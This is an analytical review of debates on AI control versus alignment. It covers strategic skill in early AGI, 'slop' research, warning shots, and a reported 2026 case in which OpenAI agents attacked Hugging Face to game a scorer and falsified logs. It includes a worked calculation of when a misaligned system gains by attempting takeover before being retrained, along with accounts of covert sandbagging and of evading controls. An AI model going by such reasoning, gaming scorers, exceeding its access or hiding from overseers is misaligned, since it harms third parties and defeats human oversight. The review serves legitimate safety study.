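Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search for its own evidence, using more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. Their small model beat all four leading models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, though newer models were available by then. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that standard methods for this kind of training could make a model extremely overconfident or reduce its output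 to gibberish, but an adapted method worked much better.

These results count against Lee's claim that waiting is the only way to grade a long-range decision. The evidence is only partial, because the events in Turtel and colleagues' study were days or weeks away. The researchers also work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Lee's complaint about biased stories has some support too. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news reports cover events that happened and rarely mention dull ones that didn't. After a company closes, journalists write less about it, so questions drawn from later news are seldom about its revenue, although a forecaster a year earlier would have had good reason to ask about it. In one set of yes-or-no questions made from news articles,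 simple programs could get more than 80% right by finding shortcuts. A model trained on such questions may learn what journalists tend to report as well as how the world works. Newer studies have taken some precautions. Afifi and colleagues filtered out information published after each question's cutoff, and people wrote the Metaculus questions.

Paleka and colleagues also show how a reckless forecaster can look skilled. In 2023, a forecaster could have picked a winner for the 2024 American presidential election and answered every question about 2025 politics as if that candidate had won. This approach had about an even chance of earning an excellent score. Strategists are hard to grade for the same reason, since a leader's reputation may rest on one or two large bets.

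Strategy also requires knowledge that forecasting does not. A strategist has to judge what would happen after each of several choices, but the historical record shows only what happened after the choice someone made. A business historian can find out how a firm fared after it cut its prices, but not how it would have fared if it had held them. A forecaster can usually ignore this difficulty because the forecast doesn't affect the event.

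In a game, developers can go back and try a different choice. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) describes an experiment with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. The researchers replayed saved positions to see how they turned out, and used the results to train a second model to judge which positions were more promising. They could then reward the model playing the game for reaching a good position long before the game ended, which helped most in the middle of the game. Developers can't replay a real country's decisions in this way. They could simulate a country, but the training would be only as good as the simulation of how people respond.

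Developers can train a system to make real-world plans using a judge's opinion of the plans instead of their results. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that developers already train research and planning systems on scores against a written list of criteria, because nobody can verify the output. This training should help a system avoid obvious blunders, but it also rewards plans that look good to the judge, so there is little reason to expect it to produce strategy much better than the judge's own.

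*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of training methods, discusses another weakness of a single score at the end of a long task. The score does not show which of many decisions earned it, and an early choice of approach may have effects that appear only much later. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) argues that slow checking also limits how much training data can exist, and that using the data more cleverly may not remove this limit. That paper is about an engineering problem, so we can't assume that all engineering is easy to check.

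Late results therefore make it harder, but not impossible, to train AI in strategy. Developers can get earlier feedback on short forecasts and in games, but they get much less on plans that take years and depend on how people respond. This makes it plausible that AI will overtake people at engineering before strategy, but we can't tell from this how large the gap will be.

### Great harm with little strategy

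Lee did not claim that even a large gap would make people safe. A system able to design self-copying machines might need no better strategy than a chatbot's to take over the world. Strategy helps overcome people who resist, and a sufficiently powerful technology could leave them little chance to resist. The system would still have to get the machines built. If that required laboratories, suppliers and human helpers, it would need to persuade or deceive people, and its poor judgement would matter again. Lee added that self-copying machines could also spread by accident.

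The first AGI might also build a second one that is much better at strategy. This resembles Bostrom's account of self-improvement, but in Lee's version the second system could be misaligned because the first made unwise mistakes in building it. Control offers little protection against such honest mistakes. Poor judgement makes them more likely, so the weakness that helps people control the first system could make the second more dangerous.

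### How much control saves

The last step of Lee's argument moves from control being more likely to work to control being more useful. As the earlier example of a 1 in 500 risk showed, the second does not follow from the first. The usefulness of control is its *marginal value*, the amount by which it lowers the risk:

marginal value = risk without control − risk with control.

The figures below are invented. They give the chance of a catastrophe if a system schemes, for three systems with different levels of strategic skill.

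| Strategist | Risk without control | Risk with control | Chance that control holds | Percentage points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 2% | 98% | 8 |
| Middling | 40% | 10% | 90% | 30 |
| Strong | 60% | 40% | 60% | 20 |

Control works most often against the weak strategist, but it prevents the least harm in that case because most of that system's schemes would have failed anyway. Even perfect control could lower the risk by only 10 points. Control prevents the most harm when used on the middling strategist, which is dangerous when unrestrained but not good enough to defeat most safeguards. Later writers built the idea of a control window around systems of this kind.

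However, Lee was comparing control with alignment, and a weak strategist also leaves less risk for alignment to remove. Suppose each of the three systems has a 1 in 5 chance of scheming, and alignment work would halve that chance. The table shows how much each measure, used alone, would then lower the overall risk.

| Strategist | Points saved by control | Points saved by alignment |
|---|---|---|
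| Weak | 1.6 | 1 |
| Middling | 6 | 4 |
| Strong | 4 | 6 |

This comparison gives Lee's conclusion more support. Control prevents 1.6 times as much harm as alignment against the weak strategist, its best result of the three, although both measures prevent little. In general, control prevents more harm than alignment if it stops a larger share of the schemes that would otherwise succeed than the share of scheming that alignment prevents. In this example, control stops 80% of the weak strategist's otherwise successful schemes, 75% of the middling one's and 33% of the strong one's, while alignment prevents 50% of scheming in every case. A poor strategist can therefore make control the better measure while making both less important. The comparison is somewhat unfair to alignment because it counts only harm from scheming by the system itself and leaves out any benefit for later systems.

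The figures also treat strategy as the only thing that makes a system dangerous, but Lee's AGI is a superb engineer. Suppose that, without control, its engineering skill raises the weak strategist's risk from 10% to 40%. If bad planning still gets it caught when developers apply control, the risk with control might be only 5%. Control would then reduce the risk by 35 points, more than for any of the original three systems. But if its technical skill also gets it past the safeguards, the risk with control might be 30%, a reduction of only 10 points. Lee's case for control is strongest when engineering skill makes a system dangerous but does not help it escape. Extreme skill at hacking would undermine that case because it could help the system escape.

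### Planning for a capable opponent

Security engineers are wary of relying on an opponent's weaknesses. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, traces one form of this caution to an 1883 article on military codes by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs wanted code systems that an enemy could steal without causing trouble, so that only the key, a secret setting that users can easily change, would need protection. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

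The principle concerns what an opponent knows, but the reasoning extends to how well the opponent plans. In the interview with Filan, Greenblatt said that people testing safety measures should look for the best plans an AI could follow rather than guess which plans a hostile AI would be likely to think of. Cryptographers similarly don't count on an attacker's psychological quirks. Measures that hold against an excellent strategist should also hold against a poor one with otherwise similar abilities, but measures designed around poor strategy may fail once a better model arrives. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris wrote in January 2025 that control research often assumes the AI is a very good strategist, although the first systems able to cause a catastrophe may not be.

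A developer who prepares for a much better strategist than the real one may restrict a system more than necessary and get less useful work from it. Control also can't fully adopt the cryptographers' approach. A cryptographer can make guessing a key hopeless, because each added binary digit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to try. Control has no equivalent of the key, and Redwood Research itself says that control fails against sufficiently capable systems, so it has to rely on some limit to the opponent's abilities.

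Lee's first step also makes it hard to rely on a system being poor at strategy. If it takes years to tell a good long-range decision from a bad one, developers cannot quickly confirm that a system is bad at making them. They may notice obvious blunders, but a system that makes none could be an average strategist or a brilliant one. Lee's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a margin of safety than to build weaker safeguards.

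## January 2025: The objection that control addresses the smaller risk

Lee had asked whether control would hold against the first AGI. A month later, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that the answer matters less than people suppose. He claimed that early systems account for only a small part of the danger, so most of the risk would remain even if control worked perfectly on them.

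### Two stages of danger

Wentworth starts with a deliberately simple model in which developers first build early transformative AI at roughly the human level, and someone later builds superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill people or permanently deprive them of power unless people first solve some hard technical problems, which he thinks nobody yet knows how to solve. Supporters of control hope the early systems will do much of that work.

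According to Wentworth, nearly all control research deals only with deliberate scheming, and only in early transformative AI. He quotes Shlegeris's claim that scheming is the main plausible source of catastrophe from the first AIs that are either seriously dangerous or extremely useful. Wentworth objects that the first AIs mostly won't be the ones that kill people. He thinks the main danger at this early stage is that these systems fail to solve the problems of the next stage.

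In a footnote, Wentworth calls 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes successfully. Even 2% is an alarming chance of catastrophe by ordinary standards, and it seems small only compared with the risk he expects from superintelligence. His case for giving control a low priority therefore depends on how dangerous superintelligence is.

### Slop in place of scheming

In the failure that Wentworth considers typical, a laboratory builds an early system that speeds up research, and its alignment team asks the system how to align a superintelligence. The system isn't scheming, but its answer is *slop*, work that looks good at first sight and is wrong. The team believes it has a solution, the laboratory goes ahead, and by the time anyone notices the mistake it is too late to correct it.

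Wentworth illustrates slop with AI-made pictures of baby peacocks, which show tiny birds with the fanned-out tail that only adults have. Someone who has never seen a chick cannot find the mistake by studying the pictures more closely. Somebody has to look at a real chick. Nobody can safely check a solution to superintelligence alignment this way, because building a superintelligence to check it might kill everyone. The team's experience doesn't help much either, since all of it comes from weaker systems.

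Wentworth expects the obvious remedies to fail too. The team could ask the system to find faults in its own proposal, or to supply evidence that the proposal will work. But arguments that sound good to the team are much easier to find than a real solution, so the system will probably find them first. Even if the team tests the system and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, its answer could still be wrong. A researcher who devises a test for slop might end up measuring something else, as often happens in poorly understood fields.

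One reader thought that if AI systems solved old puzzles in physics and made surprising predictions that turned out to be true, people would know that the systems could produce more than slop. Wentworth replied that the same systems could make real breakthroughs in physics and still produce slop in alignment. Evaluators have predictable biases when they can't verify an answer, and training then favours answers that appeal to those biases over better ones. Lee expects AI systems to be poor at strategy for a similar reason.

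Another reader argued that a system as good at alignment research as a human expert would be aware that it was writing slop, so the slop would be a kind of deception and control would cover it. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that being able to produce better research does not give a model a reason to produce it. A language model might produce excellent research in response to one prompt and poor research in response to another, because the second prompt leads it to predict what less competent people would write.

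A reader of Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) explained why slop could spread further than human error does. Scientists correct one another because separate groups make different mistakes. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the same mistake could recur throughout it, with no independent group to notice. The reader added that every part of research involves judgement, including which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't pick out the doubtful decisions and check only those.

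Real cases may not be clearly slop or scheming. In November 2026 Redwood Research discussed OpenAI's disclosure that its leading model, Astra, consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance AI capabilities. Redwood described the underperformance as covert but thought ambitious goals were unlikely to be the cause. Covert underperformance is more than an honest mistake, but without such goals it is not the bid for power that most discussions of scheming are about.

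Some of the failures Wentworth imagines are organisational. The laboratory's leaders might never ask for help with superintelligence, might want the alignment team only for appearances, or might adopt a simplified version of its solution that doesn't work. A reader objected that technical research can't fix bad leadership and that these failures threaten every kind of safety work equally. Wentworth answered that technical understanding also helps organisations. In a mature field such as electrical engineering, managers and regulators can use what researchers know without being experts themselves. But he accepted that several other branches of safety research share some of control's problems. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about slop than as a reason to move people from control to any particular alternative.

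### From one generation to the next

There may be several generations of AI between the first transformative systems and superintelligence, which Wentworth thinks makes the problem harder. The last generation before superintelligence has to solve superintelligence's alignment problems. The generation before that has to make sure its successor does so, and so on back to people, who have to make sure the first generation does its part. At each step, the next system must do the research well as well as be harmless.

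Suppose, as an invented example, that there are four such steps and a 10% chance at each that people or AI systems accept slop as a solution. If the chances are independent, all four steps succeed with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%.

The chain fails about a third of the time, even though each step is quite reliable. Perfect control of the first generation would not change this figure, unless scheming caused some of the errors.

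Wentworth doubts that control research will help later by teaching lessons that carry over to stronger systems, and says control researchers mostly don't expect it to. He imagines a future system whose written reasoning is as long as the records of a whole society. Nobody could read more than a small part of it. Some passages would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was harmless, and the text might be a poor guide to what the system would do, much as a charity can talk about reducing poverty while its work has different effects. In a comment on the post, Shlegeris said that control would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admitted the phrase was vague.

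Others thought the early systems had an easier job than Wentworth supposed. Greenblatt replied that the aim is to build trustworthy AI systems that can take over safety research, and that these need not be superintelligent. A reader who develops safety evaluations also thought it would be notably easier to build successors at least as trustworthy as humans than to solve the problems of superintelligence directly, but suspected that scheming might be the main reason this could still be very hard. If so, control would help with the step that Wentworth says it neglects.

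### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris accepted that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well. But he found the post very unconvincing as an argument that control should receive less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that stopping early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research is good in almost any plausible future. He called this a common-sense position and thought sceptics had to show why people could ignore early schemers.

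Shlegeris did not calculate the 20%. He said he hadn't justified a numerical estimate in detail anywhere, partly because that would require forecasting how the development of powerful AI would go. For example, a scheming system that escaped might push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control and would otherwise have avoided building. Such a first-stage failure could raise the second-stage risk without itself killing anyone.

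He also said that control research should include getting useful research out of scheming systems. Researchers had focused on preventing sudden catastrophes because those were easier to study, but his group planned to do more work on sabotaged research. That would bring control closer to Wentworth's main concern, although it still wouldn't cover systems that produce slop without scheming.

The two problems can also make each other worse. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Shlegeris suggested that slop would be much harder to deal with if the systems producing it were also scheming. Wentworth answered that scheming probably won't be common or competent enough at that point to be the main difficulty. He said that if both stayed at about their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment research.

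Wentworth gave several reasons why early scheming might not matter much. The most important systems might arrive before there are huge numbers of very capable ones. Simple precautions, such as reading a model's written reasoning, might still work well enough. Systems might not scheme by default, or might fail because they don't fully cooperate with one another. The future might also be so strange that the usual picture of scheming doesn't apply. He thought these possibilities together were much more likely than the standard story. Shlegeris found it hard to believe that huge numbers of AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could scheme against people without it mattering.

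In the same discussion, Lucius Bushnaq argued that developers will use any technique for getting research out of AI at least as much to build superintelligence faster as to align it. Without an agreement to pause, he said, control would not help alignment catch up with capabilities. Shlegeris replied that this objection counts against almost anything that gives developers more options. Greenblatt added that making scheming AIs do honest work speeds up research on superintelligence only to the extent that they would otherwise have sabotaged that research.

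About eight months after the post appeared, Wentworth returned to the discussion because he thought some readers believed he owed Shlegeris an answer. He said they had identified their disagreement but had not debated it. He expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth thought Shlegeris hadn't really answered the core of his criticism, and acknowledged that he had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's central belief either.

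### How the second stage decides the ranking

One reader put numbers into Wentworth's model. If *r*₁ is the risk from early systems and *r*₂ is the risk from superintelligence for those who get that far, the chance of surviving both stages is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂).

The reader assumed a first-stage risk of 10% and a second-stage risk of 99%. Spending an extra billion dollars on control would cut the first risk to 5%, while spending it on alignment would cut the second to 98%. The cuts differ in size, but both come from assuming that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of survival at either stage. Those odds rise from 9:1 to 19:1 in the first stage and from 1:99 to 2:98 in the second.

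The table shows the reader's results and then a hypothetical case in which superintelligence is much less dangerous and alignment work cuts its risk from 20% to 15%.

| Second-stage risk | Survival with no extra work | With control | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, or 98% after alignment work | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 20%, or 15% after alignment work | 72% | 76% | 76.5% |

The reader thought the gains in the first row were large enough to justify spending billions on both alignment and control, and concluded that the model was not a case against control. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks control is worthless. But alignment adds 0.9 percentage points and control only 0.05, so the same figures support Wentworth's view of which matters more. Control adds so little because 99 out of 100 of the futures it saves in the first stage are lost in the second.

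In the invented case, the two measures are almost equal because most of the futures that control saves go on to survive. Control adds 4 points, 80 times as much as before, although it works no better. Its value therefore depends heavily on what happens afterwards.

The ranking also depends on how much alignment work can achieve. To match control, it has to lower the second-stage risk by only about 0.06 percentage points in the first row, but by about 4.4 in the second. If equal spending doubled the odds of survival at any level of risk, alignment would cut the 20% risk to about 11% and raise overall survival to 80%, which is clearly better than control. Under that rule, money always does the most good at the more dangerous stage. The invented case is close only because alignment is harder to improve in it than it would be under the rule. Another reader similarly said that great progress in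 alignment would be more valuable than great progress in control but also seemed harder to achieve.

People disagree widely about the second-stage risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. His figure depends on an effort that may never happen and covers misalignment as a whole, so it can't simply replace the 99%. But it shows that someone can take the danger seriously without regarding the second stage as nearly hopeless. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

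The formula also treats the stages as separate, but neither Wentworth nor Shlegeris believes they are. If control prevented sabotage of alignment research and so lowered the second-stage risk in the invented case from 20% to 18%, the chance of survival with control would rise from 76% to 77.9%, more than alignment alone provides. But Wentworth warns that early systems are most dangerous when they make people think they can handle stronger ones. If successful control raised the second-stage risk above about 24% by encouraging such confidence, it would do more harm than good. If the second-stage risk started at the reader's 99%, even a rise to 99.05% would cancel the benefit.

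### Leike's preference for alignment

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, compared control with making the early systems themselves trustworthy. Leike's *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* answers "no", but he doesn't reject control altogether. He thinks it could let developers use models that aren't yet sufficiently aligned, and give them some protection if a model turned out to be less aligned than they believed.

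Leike finds the second reason convincing because having a more trusted model watch for suspicious behaviour takes few resources, and he sees basically no downside. The first reason interests him because a laboratory might want AI to start on alignment research before its alignment methods are good enough. A controlled system could help find better control methods, which would allow safer use of AI in research, and so on until people had systems they could trust. But this plan relies on control much more heavily than using it as an extra layer of protection does, and Leike doubts that developers can measure how much protection they have.

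The difficulty is *elicitation*, which means finding out what a model can do when it tries its hardest. A test in which a model fails to defeat the safety measures is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out its full ability. They may have overlooked some strategies, or the model may have performed below its best, especially on tasks without a clear measure of success, such as subtly sabotaging research. Leike allows that measuring control could still be easier than aligning a model, partly because testers can often see whether an attempt to defeat the measures worked. But he doesn't think developers yet know enough about elicitation to be confident.

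This doubt applies to a system that seems poor at strategy. A developer who sees it plan badly may have found a real weakness, or may have failed to draw out a skill it has. One of Leike's readers suggested testing models with more advantages than they would have in real use, so that success would leave a margin for error. Leike answered that extra help might improve a model in some ways and not in others, and that the test could still miss something unless the model was at least as good as a real schemer in every respect. That condition is harder to meet when a model's abilities are uneven, because a test that makes up for poor planning may not reproduce exceptional engineering.

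Another reader replied that alignment techniques are even harder to evaluate, and asked whether any that developers could realistically have within a couple of years would provide a large safety margin that people could be confident in. This is a serious problem for Leike's essay. His doubts show that control tests may be unreliable, but that is a reason to choose alignment only if alignment tests are better, and Redwood Research had argued that they are far worse.

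Leike also gave reasons that don't depend on measurement. He thought that current models posed little risk from misalignment, so controlling them added little, and that nobody knew how well control would work on superhuman models. He considered alignment a more complete and lasting solution, and argued for building "something that you can actually trust" instead of trying to "imprison a monster."

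A reader agreed that alignment was the better long-term answer but expected the AI race to continue even if nobody solved it. Developers would then need a way to use imperfectly aligned systems for alignment research before it was too late. Leike agreed that such systems didn't have to be perfectly aligned to help. He thought the question was how much control would add while models were clever enough to cause trouble but not yet clever enough to make control difficult. He also admitted that his objection might be partly "on spiritual grounds", because he worried that researchers were putting too much effort into demonstrating problems and controlling AI, and too little into solving alignment.

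A year later, Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He reported that simple changes to training had made Anthropic's models behave much better in tests during 2025. But he described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still understand what the models produced. He said that aligning superintelligence remained unsolved. His optimism was mostly about early systems, so it gives less reason to lower estimates of the second-stage risk than the test results might suggest.

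### What poor strategy changes

In Wentworth's model, poor strategy makes early systems less dangerous but doesn't change the risk from superintelligence. Suppose an early system plans so badly that the first-stage risk is only 2% without control, and control halves it to 1%. If alignment still cuts the second-stage risk from 20% to 15%, control raises survival from 78.4% to 79.2%, while alignment raises it to 83.3%. Control now adds less than a fifth as much as alignment does, whereas it was almost as useful as alignment when the first-stage risk was 10%.

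This reverses the earlier result, in which an AI system's weakness at strategy favoured control, because alignment work now also reduces the danger from later systems. Poor planning by an early system doesn't make that work less valuable.

As before, Lee's case holds if engineering skill keeps the system dangerous while poor planning makes it easier to catch. Suppose the first-stage risk is 10% without control, but control can cut it to 2% instead of 5%. The chance of survival with control then rises to 78.4%, compared with 76.5% with alignment. But if the second-stage risk is 99%, alignment does much better in both situations.

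None of this protects against slop, and Lee had already warned that a system with poor judgement might build a misaligned successor by mistake. In the invented case, reducing the first-stage risk from 10% to 2% does not lower the overall risk if the same weakness makes alignment research worse and raises the second-stage risk from 20% to about 27%.

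## 2025 to 2026: Do a poor strategist's failures serve as warnings?

In Wentworth's model, a failure by an early system is only a loss. But a failure that people survive can also be a *warning shot* that leads them to take the danger more seriously and handle the next system more carefully. A poor strategist seems more likely than a good one to fail where people can see it, so its weakness might reduce the danger from later systems too. Control might remove that benefit by preventing the failure.

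### Acting too soon

As titotal had noted, a misaligned system that waits to grow stronger risks losing to a rival AI. It may also lose its chance if further training changes its aims, its developers find better alignment methods, or the company replaces it with a newer model. A system that expects this may act while it is still likely to fail.

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of taking over today and would have a 4% chance in a year. If it expects a 60% chance that its developers will retrain or replace it before then, waiting gives it a 0.4 × 4% = 1.6% chance of success. Its odds are better if it acts now, although it will almost certainly fail. If it expects only a 30% chance of being retrained or replaced, waiting gives it a 2.8% chance and is the better choice.

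That system judges its position correctly. A poor strategist could also act too soon by mistake, for instance by taking a 2% chance of success for a 50% one. But a system that underrates its chances will wait. Most of the attempts people see will therefore come from systems that overrate their chances, and people will learn much less about the ones that hold back.

Critics have questioned whether a system would face this pressure. It might have no fixed aims to preserve, or it might expect its successor to have nearly the same aims. Training might also leave its aims alone once it has learned to behave well for its own reasons, since changing them would no longer improve its scores. But nothing in the training would then prevent those aims from changing by accident.

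Critics also disagreed about how rationally such a system would choose when to act. One expected some systems to act too early and others to wait too long. Another replied that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be fairly rational, so reckless attempts would come from weaker systems. That would be good news, because people would probably survive those attempts. The first critic answered that a system could understand the world well and still misjudge how to protect its own future aims, because training may never have tested that.

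A system too weak to win could instead admit to people that its aims differ from theirs and try to bargain, which would warn them without doing any damage.

### Failures that control would prevent

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that control may increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He was concerned about futures in which alignment is going badly. If control suppresses the smaller failures that would have taught people to be cautious, developers may go on to build more powerful systems, and the first failure that control doesn't prevent may be far worse.

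The invented figures below illustrate what must be true for this argument to hold. Suppose that without control, early systems have a 40% chance of causing a visible failure that people survive and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that control cuts these chances to 10% and 1%. Suppose also that more powerful later systems pose a 30% risk of catastrophe if there has been no warning. The table shows how the overall chance of survival depends on how much a warning reduces that later risk.

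| Later risk after a warning | Survival without control | Survival with control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| 20% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| 25% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

Control does more harm than good here if a warning lowers the later risk by more than about 9 percentage points. If early systems plan so badly that they have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without control, and control halves that chance, the threshold falls to about 1.2 points. Kulveit's objection may therefore be strongest for the systems that Lee thought would be easiest to control.

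Greenblatt replied by asking whether Kulveit would also favour releasing the first AGI with open weights, so that anyone could download and run it. If the harm from an escape is useful as a warning, open release looks even better, since it would also help outside researchers. Greenblatt thought someone could consistently hold this view, but he expected that acting on it would kill a great many people. A weakened humanity would also be easier to overthrow. And once anyone could run an AI able to automate AI research, people who heeded the warning would find it very hard to slow development.

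Someone could hope instead for harmless warnings from systems that behave strangely without gaining real power. Greenblatt thought that even then it would be useful to stop systems from escaping or operating secretly inside a company. Kulveit's argument is therefore a much better reason to value small failures than to permit large ones.

Control can also produce warnings, because overseers who catch a system attempting an attack have evidence of misalignment before anyone is hurt. In the middle row of the table, if overseers caught and published enough attempts to keep the chance of a warning at 40%, the chance of survival with control would rise to 73.3%. But outsiders would depend on the company to disclose the attempts, and a thwarted attempt may alarm people less than a real attack. Kulveit's concern therefore applies most to control that companies practise in private.

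### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, apply a similar argument to safety measures in general. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

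1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

They conclude that we should not provide AI safety measures, and offer this as a puzzle for anyone who finds that conclusion repugnant. They don't object to ordinary precautions such as locking a door, because a lock doesn't help create more dangerous burglars.

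The first premise is the easiest to doubt. If the chance of a failure stayed at 1% a year forever, a failure would eventually be certain. But if it were 10% this year and halved every year after that, the chance of ever having a failure would be only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people at some point, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped defenders as much as it increased the danger, the balance between the two would fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make one certain. Redwood Research needs control to work only for a limited period, which may pass without a failure.

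The second premise is plausible up to a point. The philosophers accept in a footnote that if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be, extra power makes no difference once AI can cause a failure that bad. The third premise applies to measures that block small failures while development continues, but not to measures that slow development.

The argument also compares only the first failures. The philosophers discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should clearly do so, even though this makes the first attack much larger. The philosophers agree, but reply that AI is less predictable, since the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. That reply relies on people learning from a disaster, while elsewhere the philosophers argue that people will probably learn too slowly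 to keep up with AI. If developers simply repair a system and carry on, an early failure adds to the harm without preventing a later one. The philosophers' argument, like Kulveit's, therefore depends on how much people change after a failure.

### Catastrophe without a clever plan

People may also respond badly to warnings. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, argues that most stories about artificial superintelligence (ASI) taking over require a brilliant AI because they assume fairly competent defenders. Its author thinks a system only slightly better than people in the relevant fields could defeat a society that responds incompetently. In such a society, officials might play down early warnings, even deaths, a government might order a laboratory to switch off its safety measures, companies might reject alignment methods that raised costs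 by 2%, and some people might openly help a misaligned system.

The essay collects real examples of carelessness. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an AI agent to her email, and it began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it. Such stories make it believable that people would respond carelessly, but they don't show that a mediocre system could destroy humanity. One reader thought that without rapid self-improvement, a disaster that killed everyone was much less likely than one that left survivors but wrecked the chip factories and laboratories that AI progress depends on.

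Another reader hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. The author agreed that most futures in which people survive probably include something like that. The author therefore accepts that warnings can help, but doubts that people will be competent enough to use them.

Some harm may come without a clear warning. *Slopworld 2035* depicts AI "dumber than us" disempowering humanity through hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism. People hand over power gradually, so there may be no failed attempt to seize it that would alarm them. Lee had also allowed that a sufficiently powerful technology could make up for poor strategy.

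### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents from several developers accessed outside computer systems without permission. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems.

OpenAI invited Greenblatt and two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

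Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many agents had problems that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found another way to produce the answers, but thought the scorer would disqualify them for using it. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group to cheat. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions, though in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

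The agents were misaligned in the wide sense, and they acted deliberately and partly in secret. But the investigators found that they were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power, so the attack isn't evidence about whether a system that wants to take over would try too soon.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence of how quickly people notice such failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

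The victim had therefore noticed within days, but the developer took about a week to learn what its own agents had done. The agents had already been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone realising, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The early warnings went unnoticed because oversight was weak. Better monitoring could have given OpenAI a smaller warning in May, although the public might never have heard about it.

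Even after the attack, investigators struggled to work out what had happened. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Wijk described its analysis as "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. OpenAI also limited the inquiry mostly to a single week. A failure is less useful as a warning if outsiders see only part of it and need a similar system to explain it.

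### How well did the agents plan?

The agents' main assumption was that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included that check. They could have submitted the answers they already had and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist and attacked another company in the hope of solving it. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. But they had based their assumption on the published paper about the test, and a person relying on that paper might have made the same mistake.

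The agents were better at organising themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Barak and Edelman had expected that a system rewarded separately for each task would not accept failure on one to succeed at later ones. Risking failure to help other agents is similar, so it counts somewhat against that expectation. However, OpenAI trains its agents to communicate, which may have encouraged them to cooperate. The agents also sometimes came into conflict, and the investigators could not tell how much of the cooperation helped.

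It is harder to judge how well the agents could have hidden from people. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or play a long game. She thought they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. If she is right, their getting caught is weak evidence of poor strategy. Agents that hid successfully would also not appear in the record, so tests of planning are a better guide to strategic ability than the incidents people happened to discover.

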